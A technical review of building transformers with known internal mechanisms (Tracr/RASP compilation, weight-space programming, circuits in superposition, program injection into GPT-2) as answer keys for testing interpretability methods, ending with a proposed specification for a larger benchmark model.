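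Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a position's vector from each entry and divides the result by the standard deviation. Yang and Chiang store each value twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so that normalisation doesn't damage the stored values. For example, after x, a, c, x, the stored count of x is 2/5 and that of a is 1/5. The four entries are −0.4, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.2. Their average is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation gives about −1.26, 1.26, −0.63 and 0.63. The count of x is still twice the count of a, so any comparison between them has the same result.

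To check whether round brackets are balanced, a C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position, then counts the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. The second count depends on the first, so the model needs two layers. In general, the number of layers depends on how deeply the counts are nested, so a long program can fit into a shallow network if most of its counts are independent.

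However, C-RASP can express a smaller range of programs. It has no operation for fetching the token at a computed position, which both sorting and reversing require. Yang and Chiang also think it cannot check two kinds of properly nested brackets, detect two a's in a row or multiply whole numbers, but they have not proved this.

C-RASP comes a little closer to producing a language model's probabilities. Yang and Chiang describe programs that mark every token that may come next, and the transformer gives the marked tokens the same high score. A language model can also make one allowed token more likely than another, such as "Mary" over "the", but these programs can't. Yang and Chiang suggest building C-RASP models for experiments as a next step.

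### Who writes the programs

Even with a better compiler, somebody has to write the programs, and most programmers don't know RASP. Thurnherr and Scheurer hoped that language models could write them instead. In 2024 they gave several models a description of RASP, parts of Tracr's source code and up to 20 example programs. Each model had five attempts at each of 101 tasks. A program counted as correct if it ran, gave the right outputs on 1,000 inputs, passed Tracr's validation and compiled into a transformer that also gave the right outputs.

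GPT-4-turbo, the most successful model, solved 57 of the 101 tasks. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so its failures usually came from difficulty with RASP rather than the lack of a suitable algorithm. When Thurnherr and Scheurer weighted each task by its number of RASP calls, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.29 out of 1, and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.31. This implies that the tasks GPT-4-turbo failed had about three times as many calls, on average, as those it solved. It was therefore least useful for the longer programs that the benchmark lacked most. Thurnherr and Scheurer had used an earlier version of GPT-4 to generate 49 of TracrBench's 121 programs and had written the other 72 by hand.

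These results are now mainly of historical interest, because language models have become much better at programming. Thurnherr and Scheurer expected the difficulty to fade. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the weights of small game-playing networks directly, without a compiler, and found a similar gap between Python and this less familiar form. In the game Breakout, Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, wrote a Python program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, wrote networks that scored half to two thirds as much as its programs. Newer models may therefore write RASP much better too, although this experiment did not use RASP.

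Random generation can supply far more programs than people or language models can. Thurnherr and Scheurer cite two projects from 2024, one by Thurnherr and Riesen and one by Langosco and colleagues, that generated large numbers of random RASP programs and their compiled weights to train decompilers, networks that convert a transformer's weights back into a program. This training needs many examples, but the programs don't have to be useful.

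Thurnherr and Scheurer object that these programs recombine a few basic operations at random, so the resulting models are often hard to decipher and don't correspond to realistic algorithms. In a sorting program, the count of smaller items matters because the next step uses it as a position. A random program might multiply that count by the index and then average the result over all positions with the same letter. Each step is clearly defined, but the whole has no purpose that could be described more briefly than the program itself. Random programs can also contain steps that cancel out. These programs may still be good enough for testing circuit discovery, which only has to find the parts and their connections, but they are much less suitable for testing whether a method can describe what a model is doing.

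### Interpreters and calculators in transformer weights

In 2026, several people compiled much larger programs into transformers, mostly to make language models better at exact computation. In March, the company Percepta announced a transformer that works as a computer. According to *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), the system turns C code into tokens, which the model then executes for millions of steps.

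A computer has to look up values by their address in memory. With Tracr's categorical encoding, every possible address would need its own dimension. As austegard.com explains in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, Percepta's heads use only two dimensions each and place the addresses on a parabola. One way to do this is to give address j the key (2j, −j²) and a search for address i the query (i, 1). The score is then

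2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest when j equals i. In a search for address 5, the scores of addresses 4, 5 and 6 are 24, 25 and 24. Two dimensions are therefore enough for any number of addresses, as long as the computer's arithmetic is precise enough for the squares. The same geometry speeds up the search, because the model doesn't have to compare the query with every earlier position.

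The *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, a model inspired by Percepta's, executes WebAssembly, a low-level code that web browsers can run. It has 258,000 parameters, about a tenth as many as the largest TracrBench model. It needs its own software, because some heads attend only to the highest-scoring position and others add values instead of averaging them. Researchers would have to adapt explanation tools written for softmax attention to use them on this model.

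An interpreter is also an unusual test case because its weights don't contain the program it runs. If the input is a sorting program, the model sorts, but an analysis of the weights alone could only explain how the model fetches and executes instructions. The answer key for a particular run would have to include the input program as well.

Other projects add a compiled circuit to an existing language model. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, compiled addition, subtraction and multiplication into two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. Normalisation in these models multiplies all values at a position by an unknown factor that can vary more than 250-fold. Sah therefore stores a fixed reference value next to each number. If the reference is 1 and the number is 7, a factor of 0.2 turns them into 0.2 and 1.4, and their ratio is still 7. The two models scored 99.17% and 100% on six-digit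 problems.

In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent design such circuits. The agent added new heads and MLP neurons to small language models, and in almost all sessions it left the original weights unchanged. One of its circuits multiplies numbers of up to 20 digits, although the agent could only run the model on numbers of up to 6 digits while designing the circuit.

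| Work | What the network does | Size of the compiled part |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and colleagues | translates SCAN commands | fewer than 2,000 MLP hidden units, used up to 512 times |
| *WASM Interpreter Transformer* | executes WebAssembly | 258,000 parameters |
| Sah | six-digit arithmetic | 1.1 to 2.4 million nonzero weights |
| Rivadeneira Quintero | multiplication of up to 20 digits | 100 heads and 6,252 MLP neurons |

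The multiplication circuit has more than twice as many heads as all 84 RASP-based InterpBench circuits combined, so it is much closer in size to the circuits that explanation methods have to handle in language models. But Sah and Rivadeneira Quintero set out to give models new abilities, and neither lists a test of explanation methods among the paper's contributions.

Both kinds of circuit would need some preparation to be fair tests. Sah's circuits occupy between 1,140 and 2,555 dimensions added to the original residual stream, so a method could find them by looking for weights that read from or write to the new dimensions. Mixing the new dimensions with the old ones would remove this clue.

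The main question about Rivadeneira Quintero's circuits is how good the answer key is. A compiler follows fixed rules, whereas the agent designed a new circuit in each session. An independent audit traced every weight back to the code that computed it, so there is a record of how each circuit was made. The record also has to include the circuit's mistakes. For example, adding 444,444,445 and 555,555,555 requires carrying a 1 through eight columns whose digits sum to 9. In its reports on its ten addition circuits, the agent warns that a run of five to eight such columns can cause an error. "This circuit adds two numbers" would therefore be an incomplete explanation, even though all ten circuits solved every test problem.

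*LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) uses a trained language model as the program to compile. This could produce a large test model with realistic behaviour, but explanations of it would have to be checked against another trained network, which someone would first have to explain.

### Reading written weights back into code

Goworek and colleagues tested whether anyone could explain a network that a language model had written. Their Breakout networks have two hidden layers of 32 units and no attention, so they are not transformers. GPT-6 Astra wrote one of them in a single reply, without running any code. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only six units in the first layer do anything.

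Goworek and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra to separately translate this network into Python. The models could analyse the weights but not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both programs also use the same method. Two units track the direction of the ball, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. This matches the design Astra had described when it wrote the network. The translations of three weaker networks were just as accurate and reproduced those networks' mistakes.

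But these networks are unusually easy to read. The weights into the second layer of Astra's network are all in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so its units behave like switches. A network trained to play the game has almost no zero weights, and half of its weights are smaller than about 0.08 in size. Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three new games and asked Astra to work out the games from the weights. It could usually tell where objects appear on the board but mostly missed the rules, such as what each action does. The two tests involved different tasks, so they don't measure the gap exactly, but success on the written networks clearly did not carry over to the trained ones.

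Language models also struggle to write networks for tasks that have no short program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its three attempts averaged about 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82% right, and a trained network of the same size gets 96.7%. Astra can write a network for a game in which following the ball is enough, but there is no comparably simple rule for recognising digits. Many of the tasks that people use neural networks for are more like recognising digits.

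## Putting several programs into one model

Even a model that runs a longer program performs only one task. In a language model, the same head or MLP layer can serve many tasks, and even a single neuron (one hidden unit of an MLP layer) can respond to unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work from 2020 in which neurons in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns each.

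A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a model uses superposition. One neuron can store the sum of two features and another neuron their difference. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the features' directions are still at right angles.

Sharing parts changes what an answer key has to contain. Suppose one network runs `frac_prevs`, the histogram program and `pair_balance`, using the layers that Tracr would choose for each:

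| Part | `frac_prevs` | Histogram | `pair_balance` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head in attention 1 | nothing | finds matching tokens | nothing |
| MLP 1 | marks each x | turns an attention weight into a count | marks opening and closing brackets |
| Head A in attention 2 | averages the marks | nothing | averages the opening marks |
| Head B in attention 2 | nothing | nothing | averages the closing marks |
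| MLP 2 | nothing | nothing | subtracts |

A list of all five parts would be correct for the network as a whole but wrong for each task, though nearly right for `pair_balance`. The key therefore needs an entry for each part in each task. A researcher who tested this network only on histograms would call MLP 1 a counting layer, and all her experiments would support that conclusion, even though the layer also marks letters and brackets.

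The entries also depend on the input. Head B averages only zeros on "((", so zeroing it changes nothing, but zeroing it on "()" gives the wrong balance.

### Training circuits that share MLP layers

Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, used strict interchange training to build networks of this kind. They wrote procedures by hand for four tasks, each with an answer at every position:

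- whether the round brackets so far are balanced
- whether there are more opening than closing brackets
- removing consecutive duplicates, so that "aabcca" becomes "abca" with blanks in the gaps
- keeping only the first occurrence of each letter

Researchers assigned each step of a procedure to a head or an MLP layer, then trained a separate transformer for each task to check that it could carry out the steps. Next, they trained combined networks. A number at the start of the input specifies the task, and a spare head reads it. Each task has its own heads, but all the tasks share the MLP layers. A combined network is only as wide and as deep as the largest of its single-task models, so the extra tasks have to fit into the same space.

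Swapping activity between tasks caused a problem. In Anders and Garriga-Alonso's example, the numbers 2 and 3 stand for the two brackets in one task and for "a" and "b" in another, while 4 stands for "c" and has no meaning in the bracket task. If a swap sets the task to brackets when the input is "abc", the reference procedure has no rule for the third token, so they replace it with a random bracket. The trained network still receives a 4, which doesn't indicate which bracket was drawn, so the answer counted as correct depends partly on chance. Swapping only between inputs of the same task would have avoided this, but then they could not have trained the head that reads the task number. Giving all tasks the same vocabulary would also work, but would rule out some tasks.

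The choice of training inputs matters too. Almost all random bracket strings are unbalanced, so a network can score about 99% by always answering "unbalanced". Swapping a part between two such strings rarely changes the answer, so it tests very little. Anders and Garriga-Alonso added balanced strings and strings that fail for different reasons.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained for perfect scores on ordinary accuracy, interchange interventions and the strictness test. High scores would show that the circuits stayed intact at the level of whole heads and MLP layers, but not that the tasks share neurons, because a network could reserve a separate group of neurons for each task within the same MLP layer. They hoped that training would produce polysemantic neurons but did not get to test this. A simple first check would be to swap one neuron at a time and count the tasks each swap affects.

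They also planned to test sparse autoencoders on these networks, but foresaw that it would be hard to interpret a failure to find the expected features. Either the autoencoder has failed or training did not produce the intended mechanism, and telling which requires separate evidence that the network contains that mechanism. Existing benchmarks need such evidence too. When Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the InterpBench models that were then public, they found that some did not work as intended and others had only memorised their answers.

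### Packing many small networks into a large one

Another approach is to calculate the weights of a shared network directly. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, stored several models in one set of weights and retrieved them individually. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, asked how many small networks a large one could hold if it had to run several of them on the same input. In August 2025 they added a note that some of their mathematics was wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a corrected construction, which uses only MLP layers.

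Suppose there are T small circuits with d neurons per layer, and the large network has D neurons per layer. If D is smaller than T × d, the circuits have to share neurons. The construction copies each small neuron into S large ones, and arranges the copies so that two circuits never share more than one large neuron for each small one. The weights of a layer are

W = Σₜ Eₜ wₜ Uₜ.

For circuit t, Uₜ recovers the values from the previous layer by averaging the S copies, wₜ applies the circuit's own weights, and Eₜ writes the results to the next set of copies. The sum runs over all circuits, so every circuit's weights are present on every input, even though only a few circuits are active.

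The number of circuits that fit is roughly

T ≈ D² / (z²d²),

where z is the number of circuits active at once. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. It makes sense because a layer of the large network has D² weights and each circuit needs d² of them, and a network can't hold more information than its weights can. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites a similar limit, derived by Adler and Shavit, for the number of features that an MLP can compute with. A network can store far more features than this if it never has to compute with them, because storage capacity grows exponentially with D.

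The limit comes from noise. If S is 6 and an inactive circuit shares a neuron with an active one, the inactive circuit reads 1/6 of the active circuit's signal when it should read 0. In the next layer, the inactive circuit's weights can pass this error back to the active circuits. The resulting noise first appears in layer 2. In layer l its size is about

√(z(l − 1)T) × d/D.

A toy model with one computing layer misses the main difficulty. The construction relies on ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, to keep the noise down. As long as the errors are small, neurons that no active circuit uses stay at zero and pass nothing on.

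*Rotations in Superposition* tests the construction with 557 circuits of four neurons per layer in a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. If the circuits didn't share neurons, only 250 would fit. Each circuit has an on-switch and rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle, five times in a row. A circuit has failed when its error is as large as the error from always guessing the average vector.

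With one active circuit, all 557 circuits passed this test for the first two rotations. With two active, they all passed only for the first, and with three, at least one failed immediately. The average circuit still lasted four rotations when it was the only active one. For the fifth rotation, the formula predicts a mean squared error below 0.04, but the measured error had reached about 1, the level of guessing.

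The on-switches explain much of this gap. Errors of up to 0.25 don't affect a switch. One active neighbour adds an error of 1/6, or about 0.17, which is within that limit. Two active neighbours can add 1/3, which partly switches on a circuit that should be off. That circuit then adds more noise and may switch on others.

In a comment on the post, one of its authors says that the theory works when T × (d/D)² is below 0.004. For this network, that means fewer than 250 circuits, which would fit without sharing neurons. If the same threshold holds for larger networks, a network would need 10,000 neurons per layer to hold ten times as many four-neuron circuits as would fit without sharing.

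Extra layers that remove noise could help. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that with such layers, a network of width D can imitate sparse on/off circuits of total width about D¹·⁵, even when the circuits are deep. This works for values of 0 or 1, but the angle of a rotating vector can take any value, so a correction layer would first have to round it.

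The correct explanation of these networks is known exactly, including which neurons each circuit uses, but they do not look much like trained networks. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that such constructions generally rely on sparse weights. There is a little evidence that training can also produce sparse connections. In preliminary experiments for *Circuits in Superposition 2*, toy models with one computing layer connected their circuits to only a few neurons when the inputs contained noise, but not otherwise.

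A realistic test model may not need tens of thousands of circuits. *Rotations in Superposition* mentions very early results suggesting that models like GPT-2 small rarely have more independent circuit pieces than neurons in a layer. The lack of attention heads is a bigger obstacle for a test model, since even `frac_prevs` needs one.

### Planting a program in GPT-2

A pretrained language model already has attention and natural weights, and it can do many tasks. *Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025) trained GPT-2 large to carry out a RASP program without losing its other abilities.

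They first compile the program with Tracr. Then they train GPT-2 together with a linear map that translates its residual stream into the compiled model's. The loss has three terms with equal weight:

L = L_task + L_program + L_text.

L_task rewards correct answers. L_text penalises changes to GPT-2's predictions on ordinary web text. L_program compares the translated residual stream with the compiled model's after each layer, using one minus the cosine similarity.

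GPT-2 could satisfy L_program and still get its answers some other way. To discourage this, Vergara-Browne and Soto intervene after the last layer they compare. They keep the part of the residual stream that the map reads and replace the rest with values from another training example. Later layers then have to rely mainly on the program's variables.

They planted three programs, each in its own copy of GPT-2. One checks whether each of three kinds of brackets is balanced, one counts the x's in a list of x's and y's, and one adds two numbers. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on each task without L_program or the replacement step.

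| Program | Accuracy before | Accuracy after planting | Accuracy after fine-tuning only | Perplexity after planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 0.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 569.9 |
| Counting | 0.0% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 571.4 |
| Addition | 0.1% | 95.0% | 99.7% | 572.4 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, here a collection of Shakespeare's writing. Perplexity was 569.7 before training, so planting barely changed it. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage stayed at about 59%. Changes in film-review classification scores ranged from a 3-point drop to an 8-point gain, but fine-tuning alone also moved the scores in both directions. Planting seems to have left ordinary language performance intact, although Vergara-Browne and Soto ran each experiment only once.

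The evidence that GPT-2 uses the planted program is weaker. The linear map can translate GPT-2's activity into named variables, such as the number of opening round brackets so far. In the bracket model, noise in the directions that hold these variables reduced accuracy more than noise in the same number of random directions. This shows that the directions matter, as one would expect after training that scrambled all the others, but not that GPT-2 uses each variable the way the program does. An interchange intervention could test that, for example by replacing the count of round brackets and checking whether the answer changes as it would in the program.

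Unfamiliar inputs are a harder test. The compiled programs would get all of the following right:

| Test | Planted program | Fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets: balanced strings with the last bracket removed | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Addition: a carry through every digit, as in 299 + 1 | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Counting: lists of x's only | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting: z in place of y | 4.6% | 3.0% |

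The compiled counting program ignores every letter except x, so replacing y with z should make no difference. But the replacement cut GPT-2's accuracy from 99.2% to 4.6%, so GPT-2 isn't running the planted program correctly on these inputs. The bracket model did much better. However, it also scored 99.1% on strings with a fourth kind of bracket, which its program does not cover, so the program may not fully describe that model either. Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that the models do not seem to represent the same variables on very different inputs.

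Their answer key is also incomplete, but in a different way from strict training's. It records which directions hold a variable after each layer, but not which head or MLP layer wrote it there. A researcher could use it to grade a method that finds variables, but not one that has to identify the right head.

### Comparing the three routes

| Route | Is the mechanism known exactly? | Does the model resemble a trained one? | Can the number of circuits grow? |
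|---|---|---|---|
| Strict training with shared MLP layers | for whole heads and MLP layers, if the tests pass, but not for neurons | fairly well, though it is small and has few tasks | probably, but only four tasks exist so far |
| Calculated weights | yes, for every neuron | no, and it has no attention | in theory with D², but in practice only about twice as many as without sharing |
| Planting in GPT-2 | no, and the program fails on some unfamiliar inputs | yes | perhaps, but each model has only one planted program |

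Strict training is the best starting point for a larger test model, because it covers attention and its weaknesses look easier to repair. A loss like planting's L_program could set the directions in which a strictly trained network stores its variables, filling the main gap in its answer key.

### A specification for a larger test model

The test model could have eight layers with eight heads each, for a total of 64 heads and eight MLP layers, and run 32 programs. If each program uses about eight heads and four MLP layers, an average head would be part of four programs and an average MLP layer part of 16. Each program's circuit would have about 12 parts, compared with an average of about two in InterpBench.

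| Feature | Specification |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 32 programs with a common vocabulary, including sorting, copying and looking up facts from several words |
| Shared parts | every MLP layer and most heads serve at least two tasks |
| Residual stream | 512 dimensions for about 1,280 named ones |
| Backups | in four programs, two heads do the same job, and the key lists them as a pair |
| Output | a probability for every possible next token |
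| Held-out set | 16 unpublished programs in a second network |

Tracr would need 1,280 dimensions, assuming about 40 per program. These can't all have separate directions in a residual stream of 512, so a sparse autoencoder would have something to untangle. Some inputs should require two programs at once, with one answer after the other. Otherwise the network could reuse the same directions for whichever program is active.

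A program can output, as each token's score, the logarithm of that token's share of the input so far. Softmax turns these scores back into the shares, so after "aab" the model should give "a" a probability of 2/3 and "b" a probability of 1/3. An explanation then has to account for the second most likely token as well as the first.

The answer key would list, for each part and task, the variable that the part computes, the directions that hold it and the inputs on which swapping it should change the output. People who did not build the model should then check the key in three ways:

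- They should use interventions that the training did not, such as replacing parts with averages or swapping three parts at once.
- They should try unfamiliar inputs for which the program still has a definite answer, like the lists with z in place of y.
- They should test a wrong key. For a task that both sorting and counting can solve, like the one Sun and Toneva used, the key for a sorting program should fail on a network trained to count. If it passes, the tests are too weak.

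Researchers could adjust their methods on the 32 public programs, but would report scores on the 16 hidden ones. The hidden circuits should differ from the public ones in their connections, not just their task names, because many InterpBench circuits turned out to be the same. Testing a method on networks of the same size with 1, 4, 16 and 32 programs would also show how many programs it can handle before it starts to fail.

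The main risk is that training fails. Most of Tan and colleagues' attempts at strict training failed, even though each model had to learn just one program. Training every program alone first, as Anders and Garriga-Alonso did, would identify the ones that don't work before anyone combines them. It would also favour easy programs, so the builders should publish a list of the ones they dropped.
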